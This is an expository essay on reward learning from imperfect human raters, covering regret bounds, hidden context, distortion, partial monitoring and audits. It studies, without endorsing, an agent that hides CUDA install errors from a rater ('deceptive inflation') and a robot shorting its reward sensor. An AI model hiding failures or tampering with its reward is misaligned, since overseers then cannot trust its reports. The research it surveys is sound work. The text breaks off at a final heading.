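Bias that affects only some questions may be even harder to catch. For example, raters who judge arithmetic well might all mark down answers that correct the user. If the method gives each rater a single reliability score, their good record on arithmetic will add weight to their biased scores for those answers.

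### Raters who misreport on purpose

Raters may also have a stake in the result. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to gain influence, and crowd workers who lie about themselves to qualify for better-paid tasks.

In the paper's model, a platform such as a navigation service asks N workers how likely one answer is to be right rather than another, for instance on whether a road is congested. It fine-tunes a language model on a weighted average of their reports. Later it learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each worker's weight. Each worker wants as much total weight as possible.

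A poorly chosen rule for the weights can reward lying. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If a worker believes that congestion is 60% likely, their expected weight is 0.3 if they report 60%, but 0.6 if they report 80% or more.

Hao and Duan's rule removes this incentive:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

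The outcome is 1 or 0, and α sets how fast the weights change. A worker who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a squared error of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when r equals p, so the worker does best by reporting their true belief.

Regret here means the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single worker in hindsight. Hao and Duan prove that it is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With 50 workers, the bound is 420 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.042 per round. It falls to 0.0042 per round after a million rounds. A variant that receives input from only one worker per round also has regret of order √T.

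They compare this rule with four others. They prove that methods of the Dawid–Skene type and the median can have linear regret by constructing cases where they do. In the case for the median, one worker is always right, but the median report has a squared error of at least 0.5 in every round. They prove only that workers can gain by misreporting under the other two rules, Hedge and EXP3. Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is a learning rate, and EXP3 is a version of Hedge for one report per round. In simulations with 50 workers, the average regret of all four stayed roughly flat over time, while the new rule's fell towards zero.

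The incentive to lie under Hedge can be slight. At a learning rate of 1, a worker who believes 80% does best by reporting about 90%. But Hao and Duan set Hedge's rate with the same formula as α, which gives about 0.08 for 50 workers and 500 rounds, and the best report is then about 81%. Such small exaggerations alone probably could not keep Hedge's regret flat.

The √T guarantee depends on the platform learning the true outcome after every round. Road sensors can provide that, but nothing comparable measures how helpful an essay is. If the outcome checks are wrong with probability ε, average regret rises by at most 2ε, so some error is tolerable. The guarantee also only compares the platform with the best worker, so if all the workers share a bias, the platform can match the best of them and still be wrong in every round.

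### Raters who see only part of the work

Even honest, expert raters can reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the chip. The rater sees only a log. If CUDA fails to install, the agent can either let the error appear in the log or suppress it.

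| What happens | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs successfully | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |

Hiding the error costs an extra point here because the user would rather know. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. Suppose the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped and that it hid a failure. The log is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to the rater, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows:

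| Policy | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors has the highest measured reward, by 1.0, but loses 0.5 in true reward on every task. Making the rater suspicious helps surprisingly little. With these values, hiding errors still ranks first unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, because the rater knows a visible error is bad but can't be sure that a short log is hiding one.

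The rater gets this wrong because they don't know what the agent usually does. Someone who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its failures would value the short log at −5. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge the policy's average value correctly, though they consider this case unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues define *deceptive inflation* as raising the apparent value by making the rater overestimate more. The opposite is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true value to make the rater underestimate less. For example, a distrustful rater can push an agent to print long logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that when what happened fully determines the log, and training on the ratings leads to a policy that isn't truly best, that policy shows at least one of these faults compared with any truly best policy.

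They also tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater had seen and believed. The algorithm then learned the truly best policy in three of four small tests. The method failed in a version of the CUDA task with even odds like those above, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to value hidden errors correctly.

### Accurate raters who want different things

Now suppose that every rater knows exactly what each answer is worth to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. For the poorer users, this information could decide whether they can afford college. Call the answer without it A and the answer with it B, and suppose their utilities,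 meaning their values to each user, are these:

| Group | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off users | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Poorer users | 40% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.64 |

60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and the other 40% prefer B by 1, so B has the higher average utility by 0.34. A still wins a vote, even if nobody makes an error, because a vote doesn't record how much each person cares.

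Numerical ratings could record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard least-squares fit to ratings recovers average utility, provided each rating reports the rater's utility. But people may stretch their ratings to fill the scale, giving a 5 to the answer they prefer and a 1 to the other. If 60% of them prefer A, then A averages 3.4 and B averages 2.6. A no-regret learner would settle on A, even though B has the higher average utility, and lose 0.34 of average utility in every round.

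Less consistent voters would rank the options better. Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how consistently they choose. With β = 5, better-off users pick A only 62% of the time because they hardly care, while poorer users pick B more than 99% of the time. B wins 62% of all votes. A wins only if β is above about 16. The majority's votes are split because they have little at stake, and that information is lost if they choose with perfect consistency.

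An average also hides how opinions are split. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) compare an abortion policy and a traffic policy that both have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle. They collected answers from 39 people in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes and tried to predict the full distribution of answers from those of a few people. On a five-point scale, a trained model matched simple averaging with about 44% fewer people. On a yes-or-no scale, it had almost no advantage. A full distribution would show that users disagree about A and B, though stretched ratings would still hide how much each side cares.

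### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. The model's inputs are the question and the answers, but not the user's income. Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model. They prove that the fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options when every pair is equally likely to be compared.

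The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

With only A and B, the Borda count is a majority vote, and A wins. If we add C, a list of phone numbers for financial aid offices, better-off users rank the answers A, B, C, and poorer users rank them B, C, A.

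| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best. So the ranking depends partly on which other answers the developers include. B also happens to have the highest average utility, but the table would be the same if the poorer users barely preferred B to A.

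The majority can also put A back in first place by lying. If more than a third of the better-off users claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls below 0.60 and A leads again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport, well known in voting theory, also applies to reward models.

Fitting the comparisons another way doesn't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The standard fit does get the order right if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. A and B don't meet this condition, because poorer users depart from the average much further than better-off ones, and in opposite directions on the two answers.

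Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on real data, a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, and one trained on both halves did so 25% of the time. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. That cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The method penalises answers on which judgements conflict. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but it might well also penalise B, the answer with the grant information.

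### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. Choosing A over B gives a ratio of 0.64/0.30, or about 2.1. Their utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with consistency β. With unlimited data, the bounds for large β are roughly these:

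| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept close to a reference |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and order β² | At least exponential in β, sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in this analysis it is equivalent to RLHF. Nash learning looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. The right-hand column matters in practice because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Whether RLHF's distortion is bounded under that restriction depends on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

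Gölz and colleagues give an exact expression for the bottom row, (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). At β = 1 this is 1.08, so the guaranteed loss is small. At β = 5 it is 2.53, so for every method there is some population in which it achieves at most 39% of the possible average utility. One comparison gives too little information about how much a person cares, but if the same person made each comparison many times, the strength of their preferences could be inferred from the frequencies.

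These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose far less. Nash learning has a better bound, but it doesn't always pick the better option either. If users choose between A and B with perfect consistency, Nash learning also picks A, the worse option, because A wins the only comparison.

### People whose own values conflict

So far we have assumed that each person has a definite utility for each answer. Flanigan and Si (2026) also question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person judges an automated rule by several priorities, each with its own ranking of possible rules, and the priorities may not combine into one ranking.

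Some priorities concern the rule as a whole. For example, someone might want an assistant to correct mistakes by left-wing and right-wing users equally often. Whether a particular correction serves that aim depends on how the assistant treats everyone else, so a comparison of two answers can't capture this priority. Flanigan and Si prove that developers can't detect the most extreme priorities of this kind from comparisons of single cases, even if they know that such priorities might exist.

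A person's priorities can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si use the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a thousand strangers or the person's own mother. The person may have no settled answer and, if forced to choose, may choose arbitrarily. The standard fit treats that choice like any other noisy comparison. It also can't distinguish a painful conflict from indifference, although a mistake would matter only in the conflict. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

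### Is there a true reward at all?

If people disagree, and some are divided within themselves, it isn't obvious what the true reward v(a) refers to. One could object that true regret is undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each person. Ghasemi and Crowley avoid the question by assuming a single true reward from which raters deviate. Kagrecha and colleagues note that questions about matters such as offensive language and ethics may have no single correct answer. In that case, calling either the minority's or the majority's ratings biased would itself be a moral judgement.

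The reply is that regret needs a stated standard but not a universally accepted one. Once the standard assigns a number to every action, that number can serve as v(a), and the theorem on measured and true regret applies unchanged. Suppose a learner shows answer A in each of 10,000 rounds:

| Standard | Value of A | Value of B | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.30 | 0.64 | 3,400 |
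| Utility of the worse-off group | 0.00 | 0.40 | 4,000 |
| Share of people who prefer it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The same behaviour has linear regret by two of the standards and none by the third. Gölz and colleagues choose average utility and describe it as a minimal requirement. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the standard fit underweights the poorer students' strong need for the grant, but also that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

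This resolves the objection that regret is undefined, but leaves open which standard to choose. Average utility also requires a common unit for different people's gains. B has the higher average utility only if the poorer users' preference for it is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's preference for A. That seems safe to assume about money for college, but much less safe about the tone of an answer.

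If another answer would be better for every group than the one the learner settles on, the learner has linear regret under any weighted average of the groups' utilities that gives every group some weight. The clearest example is a factual error that misleads everyone, and the objection has little force in that case.

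## When ratings alone cannot reveal the true reward

A learner that maximises the average rating loses Δ in almost every round when there is a mismatch. Another learner might do better on one problem by using the same ratings differently, for example by ignoring raters it suspects of bias or favouring the style that raters tend to mark down. But if two different true rewards would produce exactly the same ratings, no learner that relies only on the ratings can do well on both.

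### The two-worlds argument

The assistant's agreeable answers have an average rating of 4.2, and its direct answers average 3.9. Suppose its developers think either that the raters are biased and the true rewards are 3.8 for agreeable answers and 4.4 for direct ones, or that the raters are accurate and the true rewards equal the ratings. The assistant receives the same ratings in both cases, so it behaves the same way.

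| Policy | Loss per round if raters are biased | Loss per round if raters are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreeable | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always direct | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agreeable one time in three | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The policy in the last row loses 0.2 points per round whichever explanation is right, and no learner can guarantee less.

To state this generally, call each possible combination of true rewards and rater biases a *world*. Suppose that worlds 0 and 1 give every action the same distribution of ratings. There are two actions, and the one that is better by Δ in world 0 is worse by Δ in world 1. Let N be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays the action that is best in world 0. Since the learner sees the same ratings in both worlds, N is also the same. Its expected true regret is Δ × (T − N) in world 0 and Δ × N in world 1. These add up to Δ × T, so in at least one world

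Rᵥ(T) ≥ Δ × T / 2

Choosing by coin toss in every round gives an expected loss of exactly Δ/2 per round in both worlds, so the bound can't be improved. If the worlds differ only in a share q of contexts, the same argument applies to the rounds with those contexts and gives a bound of Δ × q × T / 2 over T rounds. If the loss is Δ₀ in one world and Δ₁ in the other, Δ₀Δ₁/(Δ₀ + Δ₁) replaces Δ/2. For the assistant, that is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2.

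The proof applies to any learner that receives no information that differs between the two worlds. The learner may randomize its choices, keep records on every rater, use unlimited computing power and have a full description of both worlds. The proof doesn't cover an assistant that can look up a disputed fact, because that assistant has more information than ratings.

A compromise action can lower the guaranteed loss. Suppose the better style is worth 4.4 and the worse one 3.8 in each world, so the bound is 0.3 per round. If a third style were worth 4.2 in both worlds, the learner could always use it and lose only 0.2 per round in either world. With more than two actions, the bound is half the smallest sum of an action's losses in the two worlds.

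Developers may also think that one world is much more likely than the other. If they are 95% sure that the raters are biased, they can have the assistant always give direct answers, for an expected regret of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 points per round. The ratings can't change their 95%, because they are equally probable in both worlds, so expected regret still grows linearly, but slowly. How fast it grows depends on what the developers knew before they collected any ratings.

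### Reversing the reward and the error together

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early version of this argument. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

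Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If R is the true reward of a state and C(R) the observed one, the mirrored world has a true reward of 1 − R and a corruption function that turns x into C(1 − x). The observed reward is then C(1 − (1 − R)) = C(R), as before. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen:

| Place | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirrored world |
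|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sensor rates the shower incorrectly in the first world, while in the mirrored world it rates the shower correctly and the kitchen slightly too high. In each world, the robot loses nothing per step in the better place and 0.6 in the other, so its losses in the two worlds add up to 0.6 per step wherever it stands.

The same holds for any pair of mirrored worlds. Let G be the robot's total true reward over t steps in the first world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get there. The robot's regret is M − G. In the mirrored world, its total is t − G and the highest total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy. So if every true reward and corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is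 at least half the maximum regret. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

They add that the result is not surprising, because if every corruption is allowed, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. A robot that treats the mirrored world as a real possibility might as well ignore its sensor. They therefore argue for stating which errors are possible, and assume that at most a fixed number of states are corrupt. They show that even under strong assumptions of this kind, agents that use Bayes' rule to allow for corruption can come close to the maximum regret.

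### A majority of biased raters

A theorem that reached the same conclusion with limited bias would be more informative. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, aim for this by requiring a fixed share α of the raters, less than half, to be honest. They have in mind raters who tell the truth about arithmetic but side with the user on politics, so biased raters can form a majority on only some questions. Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm that uses only ratings has a true regret of at least Δ × q × T / 4 in one of two worlds, where q is the share of disputed contexts.

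The proof needs two worlds with the same ratings, but the construction in the paper doesn't provide them. In both worlds, the biased raters give the scores that would be correct in world 1. Suppose four raters in ten are honest, and the true values of direct and agreeable answers are 4.4 and 3.8 in world 0 and the reverse in world 1:

| Style | 4 honest raters, world 0 | 6 biased raters, world 0 | Average, world 0 | All 10 raters, world 1 |
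|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.04 | 3.8 |
| Agreeable | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.16 | 4.4 |

The raters disagree in world 0 and all agree in world 1. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the two averages for direct answers, 4.04 and 3.8, are more than four standard errors apart once all ten raters have scored 30 such answers. A learner could give direct answers if the raters disagree and agreeable ones if they don't. With occasional rechecks, its true regret would be sublinear in both worlds.

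Ghasemi and Crowley argue that swapping the honest and the biased scores together leaves the mixture of scores unchanged. But the biased scores are the same in both worlds, so they don't swap. The learner can therefore tell the two worlds apart by whether the raters give two opinions or one, even without knowing who is honest. Even if the biased scores did swap, a mixture of 40% high and 60% low scores would become 60% high and 40% low, so the mixture would stay the same only if exactly half of the raters were honest.

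The construction does show that following the consensus fails. In world 0, both the mean and the median favour agreeable answers, so a learner that follows either loses 0.6 in almost every disputed round. But the theorem concerns all learners, not just those that follow the consensus.

The argument also contains a harmless slip in the constant. The losses in the two worlds are (1 − p) × Δ and p × Δ, where p is the probability of playing the action that is best in world 0. They add up to Δ, so the larger is at least Δ/2. The paper includes an extra factor of one half and gets Δ/4, a weaker bound than the argument supports.

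### A construction that works

The theorem itself is correct, and a different pair of worlds proves it. One group of raters gives the scores that are correct in world 0, an equally large group gives the scores that are correct in world 1, and the rest give every answer the same score. With ten raters split 4, 4 and 2, the figures are:

| Style | True reward, world 0 | True reward, world 1 | Raters 1–4 | Raters 5–8 | Raters 9–10 |
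|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Agreeable | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The first group is honest in world 0 and the second in world 1, so exactly four raters in ten are honest either way. Every rater gives the same scores in both worlds. By the two-worlds argument, any learner loses at least 0.3 points per disputed round in one of the worlds. If a fifth of 10,000 questions are disputed, its true regret in that world is at least 0.3 × 2,000 = 600.

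All ten raters can be accurate on the other 8,000 questions, so a rater's record there doesn't indicate how accurate they are on the disputed ones. Neither a median nor the Dawid–Skene method can solve this problem, because both use the same scores.

The construction needs two separate groups of honest raters, so it works only for an honest share up to one half. If six raters in ten were honest in each world, at least two would be honest in both, and they would have to give a direct answer both 4.4 and 3.8. If most raters are known to be honest, a learner can average each rater's scores over time and take the median of those averages, which converges to the true reward. This works only if the honest raters have no bias. The averaging must also come before the median, because the median of single scores can still rank the answers wrongly, as in the example of P and Q.

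With fewer honest raters, the loss can come close to the full Δ. Suppose only two in ten raters are honest and there are five possible answers. The raters form five pairs, and each pair rates a different answer 4.4 and the other four answers 3.8. Any pair could be the honest one, so there are five possible cases. Whichever answer the learner chooses, it loses nothing in one case and 0.6 in the other four, an average of 0.48. So in at least one case, the learner loses 0.48 or more per disputed round.

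Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same symmetry for data in general. If half of a dataset is real and the other half is a copy with its mean shifted, nobody can tell from the data which half is real. They suggest that a learner should then return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. For raters 1 to 8, the list would have two entries, "direct is better by 0.6" and "agreeable is better by 0.6". The list is useful if the developers can later check a few cases, but an assistant still has to give one answer at a time.

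### More raters and more capable learners

In the construction with ten raters, increasing the number to a thousand in the same proportions would not help the learner. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much extra sources can help when their errors are limited. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the learner's output with a reference output. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but for any one source, these differences add up to at most ω over all rounds.

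They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger, and give an algorithm with regret of order √(K/M) + ω. Suppose every source is off by one percentage point in every round. After 10,000 rounds, ω is 100. Ignoring constants, √(K/M) is 100 with one source and 10 with a hundred, but ω is 100 in both cases. After a million rounds, ω is 10,000 and √(K/M) is at most 1,000, so bias accounts for almost all of the regret that no algorithm can rule out. If ω grows in proportion to K, adding sources cannot prevent linear regret in the worst case. The proof again uses two problems with the same feedback.

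Treating the sources as unbiased can lead to much higher regret than allowing for bias. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which an algorithm that pools all the labels and allows only for random error has regret of order ω√K, up to order K. With ω = 50 and K = 10,000, that regret is of order 5,000, while a method that allows for bias has regret of order 50 to 150, depending on the number of sources.

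A more capable learner may just be better at predicting the raters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers systems that remain capable outside their training conditions.

This 2026 paper proves that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system trained on its ratings learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting the truth. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the risk remains if it would make them elsewhere.

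### Four classes of problem

Partial monitoring is the theory of learners that cannot see their own reward. It shows how fast regret must grow for a given relation between feedback and reward. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completes the classification of problems with finitely many actions, outcomes and feedback signals, and uses a spam filter as an example. The filter can label a message as spam or not spam, with a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but it receives no feedback on whether the label was correct. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam.

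| Class | Worst-case regret | Size for T = 1,000,000 | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | order √T | 1,000 | c above 0, up to 1/2 |
| Hard | order T^(2/3) | 10,000 | c above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | order T | 1,000,000 | "Don't know" not available |

The sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Every finite problem belongs to one of these classes, so none has, for example, a worst-case regret of order T^0.6.

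If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best action, because always guessing the more common type loses at most 1/2 on average. But the filter still has to answer "don't know" sometimes to find out which type is more common. After n such answers, its estimate has an error of order 1/√n, and it can lose about that much in every later round. Total regret over T rounds is then roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million messages, the filter would spend about 10,000 rounds gathering information and lose about 10,000 more through the remaining error. If c is at most 1/2, answering "don't know" adds little regret when the filter needs the information, so regret can be of order √T.

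Kirschner and colleagues give the conditions for a linear version with finitely many actions. The unknown quantities form a list θ. The reward of each action is a weighted sum of the entries in θ, and so is its expected feedback. The learner knows all the weights but not θ. Two definitions determine the class:

- A problem is *globally observable* if, for any two actions that could each be the best, the learner can work out the difference between their rewards by adding and subtracting expected feedback from any of the actions.
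- A problem is *locally observable* if the learner can do this using only actions that are not much more costly than those that still might be best.

A problem in which one action is always best is trivial. Otherwise, locally observable problems are easy, problems that are only globally observable are hard, and the rest are hopeless.

### Ratings as a partial monitoring problem

For the assistant, the unknown quantities are the true rewards of direct and agreeable answers and the average bias on each, so θ = (v_D, v_A, b_D, b_A). The expected ratings are v_D + b_D and v_A + b_A. The learner needs v_D − v_A. If it multiplies the first rating by x and the second by y and adds them, it gets

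x × v_D + y × v_A + x × b_D + y × b_A

To get v_D − v_A from the first two terms, x must be 1 and y must be −1. The sum then also contains b_D − b_A, which no other choice of weights removes, so the problem isn't globally observable. If the biases can take any value within some range around zero, the problem is hopeless, meaning that every learner has linear regret in the worst case.

Adding raters doesn't help the learner identify the true rewards. If ten raters score two styles, the learner has 20 average scores but 22 unknowns, which are the two true rewards and a bias for each rater on each style. Each new rater adds two scores and two biases, so there are always two more unknowns than scores.

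The learner's assumptions about θ matter as much as the feedback. If it knew that the biases on the two styles differed by less than their true rewards, the style with the higher rating would have to be better. Kirschner and colleagues make the same point with a game that gives no feedback. One of its two actions gives a reward of 1 under every outcome, and the other gives a reward of 0. If θ has to be a list of probabilities, the first action is always best and regret is zero. If θ can also contain negative numbers, either action may be best, and every learner has linear regret in at least one of those two cases.

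If the bias is equal for all actions, it cancels, and the difference between the two ratings is exactly v_D − v_A. The learner only needs to try the two styles, so the problem is locally observable and regret of order √T is possible. Raters can differ in generosity, as long as each is equally generous to both styles.

The simulations in Ghasemi and Crowley contain raters of this kind. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and five of the ten raters give about 1.0 to every action. Two are honest. The other three are honest in half of the contexts and reverse the reward in the rest. If reversing means reporting 1 − R for a true reward of R, the average score in those contexts is

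0.2 × R + 0.3 × (1 − R) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 − 0.1 × R

The better an action is, the lower its average score, because the three raters who reverse the reward outnumber the two honest ones. The five who praise everything add 0.5 to every action's average, which doesn't affect the order.

Comparing two actions removes any bias that both share. In one version of the *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two actions and sees only a noisy difference between their rewards. Kirschner and colleagues show that this problem is locally observable. If the raters favour one action's style over the other's, however, each comparison includes the difference between the two biases, which the learner again can't separate from the true difference in reward.

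### Bias with a known structure

A learner can achieve sublinear true regret without ever observing the true reward if it knows enough about the form of the bias. In the hiring model of Faw and colleagues, for example, each group's score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the group's share of past hires. The learner hires from each group in turn and doesn't need to know this factor. It only needs to know that the same rule applies to every group, and that the factor never falls as the share rises and doesn't change too abruptly.

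This works even if the first hiring committee favours one group, as long as the run is long enough for the early imbalance to fade. However, the regret bound can be large. If the factor equals the share and there are two groups, the logarithmic regret bound contains a multiplier of 30² = 900, apart from other constants. Faw and colleagues also prove that some extra regret is unavoidable even for a learner that knows the bias exactly. Such a learner could remove the bias by dividing each score by the factor, but for a group with 1% of past hires, this multiplies the score by 100 and its variance by 10,000.

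*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) studies a model in which every action belongs to one of two known groups. An action's true reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with unknown weights. Evaluators add an unknown amount ω to every score in one group and subtract it from every score in the other. Within a group, the scores still rank the actions correctly, so the learner needs to find ω only to compare actions from different groups.

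Suppose a company buys reports from two suppliers, and reviewers favour supplier 1. The company knows that a summary from supplier 1 is worth 30% of that supplier's full report.

| Option | True reward | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, supplier 1 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| Full report, supplier 2 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Summary, supplier 1 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 0.34 |

The two scores for supplier 1 differ by 0.56. The bias cancels in this difference, so 0.56 is 70% of the true value of the full report. The full report is therefore worth 0.80, and the bias is 0.10. Supplier 2's report is worth 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85, so it is the better one.

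A learner that buys only full reports would never find this out, so it would settle on supplier 1 and lose 0.05 per round. To estimate the bias, it has to keep buying summaries, each of which yields 0.61 less reward than the best option. The problem is globally but not locally observable, like the spam filter whose "don't know" option has a high loss. Gaucher and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can have linear regret here because they stop trying options that look inferior.

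Their own algorithm ranks the actions within each group and estimates the bias separately, abandoning the estimate if it would add too much regret. Its worst-case regret is of order κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from a small logarithmic factor, where κ measures how hard it is to tell the effect of the group from the effect of the features. They also prove that for some sets of actions, every algorithm has regret of at least κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (8e) on some problem. With κ = 1 and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 460. For a fixed problem with a single best action, their algorithm's regret grows only like ln T. The size of the bias doesn't appear in these bounds, because the learner doesn't have to estimate a large bias more precisely than a small one.

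The guarantee depends on the assumption about the bias, and the scores may not reveal that this assumption is wrong. Suppose the reviewers also overrate everything from supplier 1 by 10% of its true value. Its full report then scores 0.98 and its summary 0.364. The same calculation gives 0.616 / 0.7 = 0.88 for the full report, more than the 0.85 for supplier 2, so the learner chooses supplier 1 and loses 0.05 in almost every round. The scores fit the learner's model perfectly, so collecting more of them wouldn't expose the error, but an audit of the reports' true value could.

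## What independent checks on the raters can achieve

If two worlds produce the same ratings, a learner can't tell them apart from ratings alone. Audits can reveal the difference because they measure the true reward without relying on the raters. Audits are usually expensive, so it is useful to know how few are enough.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose the true reward runs from 0 to 1 and, in disputed contexts, the better style solves the user's problem 60% of the time and the other style 40%, so Δ = 0.2. Suppose also that the ratings don't show which style is better. An audit checks whether the answer just given solved the problem. If a direct answer succeeds or an agreeable one fails, the audit counts as a vote for direct answers. Otherwise, it counts as a vote for agreeable ones. Each vote has a 60% chance of favoring the better style.

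After n votes, the better style leads by nΔ votes on average, with a standard deviation of about √n. The lead reaches one standard deviation when n = 1/Δ², which is 25 votes for Δ = 0.2. If a fifth of all contexts are disputed and the developers audit 5% of rounds, one round in a hundred produces a vote, so 25 votes take about 2,500 rounds. About 500 of those rounds are disputed, and a wrong choice in each adds 0.2 to the true regret, so the true regret up to that point is at most about 100.

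Twenty-five votes favour the better style only about 85% of the time. A learner that stopped auditing there would still have linear expected regret, because of the other 15%. A learner that keeps counting and always uses the style that is ahead does much better. On average, the wrong style leads after only 1/(2Δ²) = 12.5 of all the votes ever cast, counting each tie as half. With an audit rate of p, each vote stands for 1/p = 20 disputed rounds before the next one arrives. The learner's expected true regret therefore never exceeds

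12.5 × 20 × 0.2 = 50, or in general 1/(2pΔ)

The share of disputed contexts drops out, because rarer disputes slow down the votes and the losses equally.

In their paper on contextual bandits, Ghasemi and Crowley also arrive at 1/Δ² audits, which they treat as a constant. In their proof, an audit reports whether the chosen action was the best one, but they then treat the result as random, with probabilities that differ by Δ. If the result were exact, one audit in a disputed context would settle the question. The 1/Δ² figure applies to noisy audits, such as checking whether one particular answer happened to work.

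### When the two styles are nearly equal

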